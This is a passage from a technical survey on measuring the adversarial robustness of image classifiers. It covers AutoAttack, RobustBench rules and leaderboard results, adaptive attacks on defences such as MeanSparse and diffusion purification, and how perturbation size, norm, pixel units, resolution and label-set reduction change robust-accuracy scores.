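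Testers had long used the unscaled difference between the highest wrong logit and the correct logit as a loss, which avoids most of this trouble. Across Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ models, this loss did up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better.

### What changes with the label set

For a chosen target class t, the suite uses

targeted DLR = −(f_y − f_t) / (f₍₁₎ − (f₍₃₎ + f₍₄₎)/2).

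The denominator differs because the original one fails when the target is the class in third place and the image is still correctly classified. In that case it equals f_y − f_t, so the loss is constant at −1 and its gradient is zero. Including the fourth logit avoids this, but it means that the standard suite needs at least four classes. A tester with a two-class or three-class dataset has to replace part of the suite, and the result is no longer a standard AutoAttack score.

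AutoAttack's targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the largest logits on the unaltered image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the suite tries all of them. It leaves out 90 of the 99 wrong classes on CIFAR-100 and 990 of the 999 on ImageNet. A subset of ten hand-picked ImageNet classes also has nine wrong classes, so the same settings cover all of them. With fewer than ten classes, the tester has to lower the number of targets.

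Limiting the attacks to nine targets saves computing time, since each extra target requires another full run. Croce and Hein chose targeted attacks because they worked better even with this limit. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of the DLR attack gave a lower score than the untargeted version with five restarts in 35 of 36 cases. They also chose the targeted version of FAB because the untargeted version computes a gradient for every class at each step, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes.

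The classes with the largest logits aren't necessarily the easiest to reach. On a linear model, the distance to a wrong class is the gap between its logit and the correct class's, divided by the fastest rate at which a change to the image can close that gap. A class with a low logit can therefore be nearer than the runner-up if its gap closes faster. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that chooses target classes by assuming networks are almost linear over medium distances, then runs APGD against those classes. On robust ImageNet models, it was five times faster than AutoAttack and succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, as well as some others.

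On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, MALT lowered one model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66% and another's from 38.83% to 38.77%, which is one image and six images out of 10,000. AutoAttack missed very few successful attacks on these adversarially trained networks by skipping 90 classes. It could miss more on ImageNet, where it skips eleven times as many.

### The re-evaluation of 2020

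Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 published models from 35 papers, and the results made it the standard. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original paper had used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation.

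The results for single attacks show why the suite has four attacks. The table gives the accuracy of five of the networks, at an ε of about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Network | Originally reported | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
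| CIFAR-10, adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

In the reported figures, adversarial interpolation training beat training with unlabelled images by 6 points. Under AutoAttack, it trailed by 23 points and also did worse than the older network of Mądry and colleagues. Testing with APGD-CE alone would have confirmed the reported order, which was wrong.

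APGD-T was the most dependable of the four attacks. The robust accuracy it measured was never more than 12 points above that of the best single attack on the same model, while the largest gap was 89 points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB-T. But no attack was redundant everywhere. For example, Square Attack was often the weakest on CIFAR-10 but usually the strongest on MNIST.

Croce and Hein also tested classifiers with a random component, and scores fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine cases. For these classifiers they used a different version of AutoAttack from the one for deterministic models, with 20 gradients averaged at each step and only untargeted losses. They also left out FAB, because the adversarial examples it finds lie so close to the border between classes that a little randomness undoes them.

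### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench grew out of a leaderboard for AutoAttack. Its organisers use the same dataset, norm and ε for every model in a ranking, though researchers disagree about whether the chosen values of ε are too large. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves on the weights that researchers submit.

Croce and colleagues also restrict which models may enter:

- The model's gradient with respect to the image must not be zero in general. Some defences round pixel values to a few levels, which makes the gradient zero and leaves the tester with gradient-free attacks, which are weaker.
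- The model must be deterministic. A random model can label the same image differently on two runs, so robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
- The model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Computing a gradient through such a loop is very expensive or impossible.

The organisers impose the restrictions because defences of these kinds mostly make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They accept that the restrictions bias the leaderboard, and prefer that to listing scores they can't trust.

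AutoAttack can still fail on a model that obeys all three rules. When the organisers wrote their paper, the known case was the k-winners-take-all network, which Xiao and colleagues presented in 2020. In each layer, the network keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is unreliable for finding an attack.

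Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, but the results of its individual attacks were suspicious. FAB-T left accuracy at 79.28%, the network's clean accuracy, so it found no adversarial examples. Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, lowered accuracy more than 10 points below what the three white-box attacks had left, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. Even this figure is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. According to a note on the leaderboard, an adaptive evaluation of another network with the same defence found 0.16%.

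After this case, the organisers built a warning into AutoAttack. It appears whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks, which on CIFAR-10 means more than 20 images. The leaderboard marks such entries as potentially unreliable. It also shows both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score that any attack has achieved, and it ranks models by the lowest score.

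### The leaderboard in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose, counted 186 robust models on RobustBench. The table combines its counts with the best score in each ranking. The scores for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞ come from the April 2026 leaderboards, and those for the other two rankings come from the documentation of Croce and colleagues' software.

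| Ranking | ε | Robust models | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 59.68% |

The top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard is a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, and its clean accuracy is 93.68%. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so this is the best model submitted by then and may not be the best that exists.

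RobustBench's two columns rank different models first. MeanSparse has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but is second in the other column, with 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. Bunzel calls it the most robust CIFAR-10 model and gives the 75.28%. Anyone quoting a RobustBench score should say which column it comes from, because a few models' two scores differ by more than the gap between neighbouring ranks.

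### Standardised or adaptive evaluation

An adaptive attack is one that a tester designs for a particular model after studying how it works. Croce and colleagues consider such attacks very useful, but point out that they take a lot of time and nobody can standardise them. They argue that a fixed suite is mostly accurate enough for models within the three restrictions. Scores are also harder to compare if a different person designs a different attack for each model, because they partly reflect each attacker's skill and persistence.

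The RobustBench leaderboard partly supports the reliability of AutoAttack scores. Of its 99 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ entries, 16 have a best known score below their AutoAttack score, and for 11 of those 16 the difference is at most 0.13 points. The evidence is weaker for the other 83, since the leaderboard does not show how hard anyone tried to beat AutoAttack on them.

The five models with larger differences all have an unusual component. One is the k-winners-take-all network, and another is a mixture of two classifiers, where the gap is 0.37 points. The other three add something to an existing robust network. The same happened once on CIFAR-100. The leaderboard also lists the original network in these four cases, so readers can see what the addition seemed to achieve.

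| Addition | Original network, best known score | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

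In every case, AutoAttack showed an improvement in robustness where a better attack showed a loss. The standard suite got the direction of the effect wrong, which is a worse error than overestimating robustness by a point or two.

Both of the better attacks were simple. MeanSparse suppresses small variations of a network's internal features around their average, which also blocks the gradient. The adapted attack uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real model forwards but replaces the MeanSparse step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. For the Neural ODE model, the tester ran APGD on the original network and tried the resulting images on the modified one. The leaderboard had marked the Neural ODE model as potentially unreliable, but not the MeanSparse models, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a score is right.

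The best-known argument for adaptive evaluation is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr and colleagues (2020). According to Croce and colleagues, it found that new adaptive attacks could still break many defences whose authors had already tried to evaluate them adaptively. This shows that a defence needs an attack made for it, but also that an adaptive evaluation by the defence's own authors can fail just as a weak standard attack can.

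Diffusion-based purification is a more recent example. The defence adds random noise to an incoming image, uses a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) to clean it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The cleaning is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises a 2025 re-evaluation by Kassis and colleagues, which found two faults in earlier tests. The tests computed gradients through the long cleaning process incorrectly, and they ran the random process too few times, often only once per image. With both faults corrected, the defence's robustness collapsed. According to Talluri, a second group confirmed this independently with a system called DiffHammer.

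Testing with only one run per image can overstate a defense's robustness. Suppose an altered image fools the defended classifier on 30% of runs. A single-run test would count the defense as successful on that image 70% of the time, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The defender can counter this by cleaning each image many times and taking a majority vote, which would label the image in this example correctly almost every time. Kassis and colleagues' attack also defeated the majority-vote version.

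RobustBench would not have ranked these defences, because they are randomised. Its restrictions exclude many of the models for which adaptive attacks matter most, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to. RobustBench calls AutoAttack and adaptive attacks complementary and invites outside evaluations, partly because researchers may otherwise design defences that resist only AutoAttack.

Talluri sees a sharper conflict and lists "fixed suites are reliable" among the claims that later work contradicts. He cites a benchmark on which models did worse than random guessing against the worst of nine attacks at 20 strengths. But a model can fail that test and still have an accurate AutoAttack score, since the benchmark allows kinds and sizes of change that the standard threat model forbids. More relevantly, he also reports that an attack called Margin Decomposition is stronger than AutoAttack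 on 16 of 20 defended models. He doesn't give the size of the differences, and on ordinary adversarially trained networks they could be as small as the hundredths of a point on the leaderboard.

If every model being compared on a custom dataset is a plain adversarially trained network, the full suite will probably rank them correctly unless they are very close in robustness. A model with an added component needs an attack that works around that component. The easiest one to try first is a transfer attack, which uses adversarial examples generated on the same network without the component.

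### Shortened suites

The full suite takes a lot of computation, and many papers run only part of it. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, is unusually open about leaving parts out. The paper proposes a new final layer for existing robust networks that classifies an image by the distance between its features and a typical feature vector for each class. To test it on a single graphics card, Wang left out FAB, reduced the APGD attacks from 100 steps to 40 and used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. The ImageNet tests used Wang's own selection of 5,000 validation images, five per class.

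Wang estimates that the resulting scores are about 0.5 points above those on the leaderboard. The paper re-tests eleven published models before changing them, so readers can check this estimate.

| Unmodified model | Leaderboard | Shortened suite | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 74.1% | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 70.69% | 71.3% | +0.6 |
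| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.73% | 67.7% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (2022) | 57.61% | 58.0% | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 42.7% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 39.18% | 38.6% | −0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-20 | 31.91% | 31.5% | −0.4 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.68% | 58.3% | −1.4 |
| ImageNet, MeanSparse ConvNeXt-L | 58.22% | 58.5% | +0.3 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem | 49.46% | 48.1% | −1.4 |
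| ImageNet, ViT-B | 34.40% | 33.0% | −1.4 |

The estimate holds for three of the eleven. Five models scored lower than on the leaderboard, which a weaker attack on the same images could hardly have caused. The most likely reason is the choice of images. Testing on a random quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set can shift a score near 70% by about 1.6 points in either direction, enough to hide the effect of a shorter attack. On ImageNet, three models each scored 1.4 points lower, so Wang's images were probably somewhat harder than RobustBench's, or the software prepared them differently.

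These scores can't be converted to leaderboard scores with a single correction, because the differences range from −1.4 to +0.6. The order of two models also changes, with Swin-L ahead of the MeanSparse model on the leaderboard but behind it in Wang's test. However, the leaderboard score for MeanSparse may come from an adapted attack that Wang did not use.

The new layer raised the best CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%. Comparing that 76.4% with the leaderboard's 73.71% would overstate the gain as 2.7 points instead of the 2.3 measured in the paper. Wang argues that the cuts don't affect comparisons within the paper, since every model faced the same settings. This argument is stronger for the eleven original networks than for the modified ones, because Wang says the new layer masks gradients. The paper therefore runs its gradient-based attacks indirectly, through the original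 final layer and through a smoothed copy of the new one. It also runs Square Attack directly on the modified model, which can find some of the adversarial examples that the indirect attacks miss. Any that both miss would make the new layer look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein's results show that the effect of removing attacks from the suite depends on the network. On the network trained with extra unlabelled images, APGD-T alone gave a robust accuracy of 59.54% and the whole suite gave 59.53%, a difference of one image. On a network from a 2019 paper on bilateral adversarial training, APGD-T alone gave 33.61%, FAB-T gave 31.19% and the suite gave 29.35%. Leaving out FAB is therefore harmless for the first network but may overstate the robustness of the second, and a tester with a new model does not know in advance which of the two it resembles.

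An example in RobustBench's documentation shows how a score depends on both the attack and the images. The network trained with unlabelled images, which scores 59.53% on the leaderboard, is attacked on only 50 test images. Its accuracy is 58.0% under PGD and 52.0% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Both figures are lower than the leaderboard score, even though the attacks are weaker than the full suite. A paper that reports such a score should list the attacks, steps and images instead of writing "AutoAttack", so that readers don't mistake it for a leaderboard score.

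## Perturbation size, norm and image resolution

A robust accuracy score applies to only one perturbation size, even if the tester lists every attack, step and image. The tester chooses that size, the norm used to measure it and the resolution of the images. Changing any of these changes the score and can change which model ranks first.

### Robustness curves

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed treating robustness as a function of ε instead of fixing one value. Their robustness curve plots the robust error, the share of images on which some permitted change makes the classifier wrong:

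E(ε) = 1 − RA(ε).

The accuracy curves in AttackBench show the same information, flipped vertically. Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which counts the images whose predicted label a permitted change can alter, whether or not that label was correct. A classifier that labels every image "truck" has a perfect margin curve and a 90% error rate on CIFAR-10, so the margin curve can't replace the robustness curve in a comparison.

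Unless one model has higher robust accuracy at every perturbation size ε, the ranking of two models depends on the size tested. Curves of accuracy against ε often cross because their value at ε = 0 is clean accuracy. If one model has higher clean accuracy and the other has higher robust accuracy at the tested size, their curves must cross somewhere between zero and that size.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) plots the curves of five published CIFAR-10 networks with the same small architecture (two convolutional and two fully connected layers). One network was trained normally, and the other four with different robust training methods. KW lowers a provable upper bound on the loss. MMR + AT adds a penalty to adversarial training that pushes the borders between classes away from the training images, and MMR-UNIV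 uses a version of that penalty meant to cover several norms. The table shows robust error under ℓ∞, so lower is better.

| ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | KW | MMR + AT | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Of the four robust methods, adversarial training is the best at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, and the errors come from PGD with default settings, so a stronger attack could change that rank. The change in its ranking relative to KW is much more certain. Adversarial training leads KW by 5 points at 1/255, then trails it by 11 at 4/255 and 19 at 8/255. A stronger attack could close the gap at 8/255 only if PGD had missed 19 points more error on the KW network than on the adversarially trained one.

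All three sizes are within the range that CIFAR-10 papers use, so researchers could honestly recommend either method. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of the 22 adversarial robustness papers they checked, from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, gave results for only one size.

Testing at a few more perturbation sizes helps, but in general it can't settle which classifier is more robust. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there is a dataset on which one classifier has the lower robust error at every size in the first set, and another classifier has the lower robust error at every size in the second.

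A small example shows how the proof works when each "image" is a single number. Classifier A has its border at −4 and classifier B has its border at 4. Each gives label 1 to numbers above its border and label 0 to numbers below it. Four images with label 0 lie to the left of −4, two of them 1.5 away from it and two 3.5 away. Three images with label 1 lie to the right of 4, one of them 0.5 away and two 2.5 away. Both classifiers label all seven correctly. Each image is more than 8 away from the farther border, so changes of 8 or less can fool only A on the images with label 0 and only B on the images with label 1.

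| Perturbation size | Images on which A fails | Images on which B fails | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | B |

Adding more images at suitable distances can make the classifiers' robustness ranking change any number of times. But the theorem allows the data to be constructed for this purpose, so it doesn't show how often such changes occur with real models.

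### How much real rankings move

Scionis and colleagues tested 20 published robust models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images each. They ran AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes and ranked the models at each size. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

Some of these changes in ranking mean little. Two of the CIFAR-10 models both have 67.8% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ size, so their order depends on a handful of images. At very small sizes, the ranking is close to that by clean accuracy. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found just one pair of models that changes order only above the standard size, which suggests that most of the ℓ∞ changes happen below it. The pair is two ImageNet models, I1 and I3. At the benchmark size of 4/255, I3 has 54.1% robust accuracy and I1 has 45.3%,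 but I3's robust accuracy falls faster at larger sizes and I1 overtakes it.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the whole curve, using a number they call the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). They compute it as follows:

1. For each model m and image i, run a set of attacks and record d_m(i), the length of the smallest change that fools the model. If the model already misclassifies the image, the distance is 0.
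2. For each image, take the largest of these distances over all the models, d\*(i). An imaginary model with these distances would be as robust on every image as the best real one. Its curve is the "defense frontier".
3. Divide the area under the model's robust-accuracy curve by the area under the frontier.

The area has a simple meaning. An image at distance d adds 1/N to the height of the curve from 0 to d and nothing after that, so the area is the average distance over the N images. The index is therefore

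DOI(m) = Σ d_m(i) / Σ d\*(i), summed over the images.

The index ranks models by the average size of the smallest change to an image that makes them misclassify it. Adding a model to the pool can lower the index of every model already there, but it doesn't change their order.

A model can have a larger average smallest fooling change and still misclassify more images at a given perturbation size. Suppose the smallest change that fools model A is 5/255 on every image, while for model B it is 1/255 on half of the images and 11/255 on the other half. B has the larger average, 6/255 against 5/255, and so the higher index. But with perturbations limited to 4/255, A classifies every image correctly and B only half.

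The ImageNet results contain a milder case. I3 has the highest robust accuracy of the ten models at 4/255, 54.1%, but ranks fourth by the index, with 75.0%. The model with the highest index, 83.9%, has 54.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. Someone who cares only about 4/255 has no reason to prefer either. I3's lower index does show that it is weaker at other perturbation sizes, although the curve would show which ones.

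The index counts every perturbation size equally, up to the largest one that any model in the pool withstands on any image. This is meant to avoid choosing an ε, but equal weighting is also a choice. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a model is robust to small or to large changes, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them. The values also depend on the set of images and the pool of models, so a DOI from a custom dataset can't be compared with a published one.

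### Why one norm does not convert into another

For an image with d numbers, the two usual norms satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖∞.

The right-hand side is reached when every value changes by the same amount. The table shows the ℓ2 length of such a change and the ℓ2 limit that Scionis and colleagues use for the same dataset.

| Image | Numbers per image | ℓ∞ limit | ℓ2 length of a full ℓ∞ change | Separate ℓ2 limit |
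|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.0 |

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations whose ℓ2 norm is more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. But the ℓ2 limit allows an attacker to change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times as much as 8/255. Because each limit allows perturbations that the other excludes, no factor converts a score in one norm into a score in the other.

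The choice of norm can change which of two linear classifiers ranks as more robust. If a classifier's score is w·x + b, the distance from an image to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm and |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that, for a single linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the robustness curve. But the amount differs between classifiers. Suppose that, on a two-pixel image, classifier A has weights (1, 0) and a score of 1, and classifier B has weights (1, 1) and a score of 1.7. B is more robust in the ℓ2 norm, where the distances are 1 for A and 1.20 for B, but A is more robust in the ℓ∞ norm, where they are 1 and 0.85. The ranking changes because B uses both pixels, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change both by the full amount.

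The same happens with large networks. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks only against ℓ∞ changes and then tested them in other norms. They also tried replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a "convolutional stem", a few layers of small overlapping filters. These are the results under AutoAttack for three networks of similar size:

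| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60% | 38.02% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 49.46% | 48.42% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 48.08% | 50.40% |

The new stem adds less than one point for ConvNeXt-T under ℓ∞ but more than ten under ℓ2. ViT-S ranks last of the three in one norm and first in the other. Two of the ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues tested differ even more, with robust accuracy of 45.3% and 46.1% under ℓ∞ at 4/255 but 4.8% and 25.6% under ℓ2 at 3.0.

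### Units and scale

Image software stores pixel values in several ways. Files usually hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, attack libraries mostly expect values from 0 to 1, and many networks expect standardised values, (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training pixels. A change of size a in standardised values is a change of only σ × a on the 0-to-1 scale. With σ = 0.225, typical for ImageNet, an attack that applies ε = 4/255 after standardisation really allows

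0.225 × 4/255 = 0.9/255.

This mistake makes a model look much more robust than it is. A ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, trained by Singh and colleagues, has 56.1% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 66.9% at 2/255. Its robust accuracy at 0.9/255 must be at least 66.9%, so using the wrong unit would add more than ten points to the reported figure.

Clipping can cause an error in the other direction. With μ = 0.45, valid standardised values run from −2 to about 2.4. An attack that clips them to between 0 and 1 sets every darker-than-average value to 0, which can cause mistakes unrelated to the permitted change. The simplest remedy for both problems is to make standardisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values.

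Even in the right units, whether a change is small depends on the dataset. Risse and colleagues measured the distance between the closest two images of different classes in samples of several datasets. In the ℓ∞ norm, it was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. If two such images are a distance D apart, the image halfway between them is within D/2 of both. A classifier can give that image only one label, so no classifier can be robust on both originals once ε reaches D/2. This limit is about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 but only about 9/255 for the traffic signs, just above the usual 8/255. It concerns only the closest pair, so it is a poor guide to average scores. Still, it is easy to check on a custom dataset before reusing an ε from another one, particularly if some of the images are very dark or nearly identical.

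### Image resolution

A larger image gives the attacker more values to change. To measure the effect, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank each image in three datasets (vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated pictures sorted by generator) to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They trained a separate network for each resolution, 192 in all, and measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

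For the most robust network at each resolution, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between the smallest and largest images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as resolution grows. This is true in their unit, but the squared ℓ2 length of a change is the mean squared change times the number of values, and the number of values grows 39-fold over the same range. The next table converts their results for one network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the food pictures.

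| Image side in pixels | Mean squared change | Typical change per value (root mean square) | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.000316 | 4.5/255 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 0.000149 | 3.1/255 | 2.71 |
| 256 | 0.0000865 | 2.4/255 | 4.12 |
| 400 | 0.0000568 | 1.9/255 | 5.22 |

On the largest images, the attacker needs less than half as much change per value as on the smallest, but more than twice as much in ℓ2 length. The high-resolution network would therefore look the most robust if the same ℓ2 limit were used for all four resolutions. The two measures agree only if the mean squared change falls more than 39-fold, as it did for some ordinary networks on the AI-generated pictures.

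Singh and colleagues discuss how to set ε for ImageNet images of different resolutions. If ε stays fixed under ℓ2, the average change per value, ε/√d, shrinks as the image grows, so the attacker becomes weaker. If ε grows in proportion to the side of the image, the average stays the same, but the attacker can change a single pixel by more. They chose the second option, so an ℓ2 limit of 2.0 at 224 pixels becomes 2.29 at 256 pixels. Either choice changes what the attacker can do, so anyone comparing robustness across resolutions has to state which one they used.

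The ℓ∞ limit needs no such conversion because it applies to each value separately. Higher resolution can help the classifier, although under this limit it would be expected to help only the attacker. Singh and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem at 224 × 224, then tested it on larger and smaller versions of the same images without further training.

| Test | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
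|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Robust accuracy, 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| Robust accuracy, 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At 4/255, changing only the image size gains the network 1.2 points. Many neighbouring models on a leaderboard differ by less than that, so testing two models at different resolutions can reverse their ranking. At 8/255 the benefit is smaller, and at 288 pixels the attacker's extra freedom already outweighs it.

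Many pipelines enlarge small images before classifying them, for example from CIFAR-10's 32 pixels per side to the 224 that a pretrained transformer expects. The tester can then attack either the small image or the enlarged one. Enlarging an image b times per side multiplies the ℓ2 length of a change by b, a fact used in a proof in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). In the CIFAR-10 example b is 7, so an ℓ2 change of 0.5 on the small image becomes 3.5 on the large one. If the pipeline enlarges the image by copying pixels, the ℓ∞ size of the change stays the same.

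Under ℓ∞, an attack on the enlarged image should be at least as strong as one on the small image, because it can make every change possible on the small image and also finer changes that vary within each copied block. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) found this pattern in systems that detect images from unfamiliar classes, where attacks on the small images had less effect at the same perturbation size. A paper that enlarges its images needs to state which version it attacks.

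### Is 8/255 too large because it is easy to detect?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz and colleagues argue that AutoAttack at the benchmark's perturbation size of 8/255 alters images so heavily that a simple detector would catch almost every attack, and that this problem gets worse as resolution increases.

The detector computes a Fourier transform, which describes an image by how strongly it varies at coarse and fine scales. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, is trained to tell attacked from unaltered images by these strengths. One version uses only the pixels, and the other also uses the network's internal features. An attack's success is measured by the share of images on which it both fools the network and escapes detection.

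On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 8/255 fooled an ordinary network on every image, but the pixel-based random forest detected all the altered images. On ImageNet images shrunk to 32, 64 and 128 pixels, the undetected share was 11.0%, 4.3% and 0.7%. The share probably falls because a fixed change per pixel gives the detector more evidence in a larger image. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74 at 32 pixels and 6.95 at 128. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that fools the network, escaped detection about half the time at every resolution.

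Lorenz and colleagues don't count false alarms in their main measure, but their other figures imply that the pixel-based detector, which caught nearly all the attacked ImageNet pictures at 8/255, also flagged between 33% and 39% of the unaltered ones. At 128 pixels, the version that uses internal features flagged only about 3% of the unaltered pictures and missed 0.3% of the attacked ones.

Perturbation size strongly affects the results. At 1/255 on ImageNet, the pixel-based random forest missed about half of the altered images, no better than chance, while the feature-based one missed about 6%. AutoAttack still fooled the undefended network on nearly every image at that size.

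The main weakness of the objection is that no attacker in these tests knew about the detector. Lorenz and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attacks. Under the white-box threat model that benchmarks assume, the attacker would know about the detector and search for a change that fools both it and the classifier. AutoAttack is designed to fool only the classifier. It is also not designed to keep a change smaller than ε, whereas DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are designed to minimise the change, so part of the difference in detectability comes from the difference in size.

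Robust accuracy doesn't measure detection, because a detector placed in front of the classifier doesn't change the labels the classifier gives. Anyone deploying the two together should test them as one system, using an adaptive attack and counting false alarms.

The experiments also used a network with no adversarial training, which AutoAttack defeats with perturbations far smaller than 8/255. For such a network, 8/255 is needlessly large. But adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks differ by tens of percentage points of robust accuracy at 8/255, so it still separates more robust models from less robust ones. The objection is stronger against using 8/255 on images larger than CIFAR-10's, and RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet.

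## What happens when the classifier has fewer classes to choose from

Robust accuracy also depends on the label set, the list of classes the classifier chooses from. A custom dataset often has far fewer classes than the public dataset it comes from, such as ten of ImageNet's 1,000. Researchers reduce the label set in at least five ways, and "we tested on a ten-class subset" could mean any of them.

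| Procedure | What the researcher does | Wrong answers left | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected images, full label set | attacks only images from the ten classes | 999 | none |
| Logit masking | also ignores the logits of the other 990 classes | 9 | none |
| New final layer | keeps the network's features and trains a ten-class layer on top | 9 | last layer |
| Training from scratch | trains a new network on the ten classes alone | 9 | whole network |
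| Merging | accepts any class from the right group as correct | all classes outside the group | none, or the whole network |

Merging appears twice in the last column because a researcher can group a network's predictions after training or group the labels before training. Tsipras and colleagues grouped the labels before training, combining 118 ImageNet classes into a single "dog" class.

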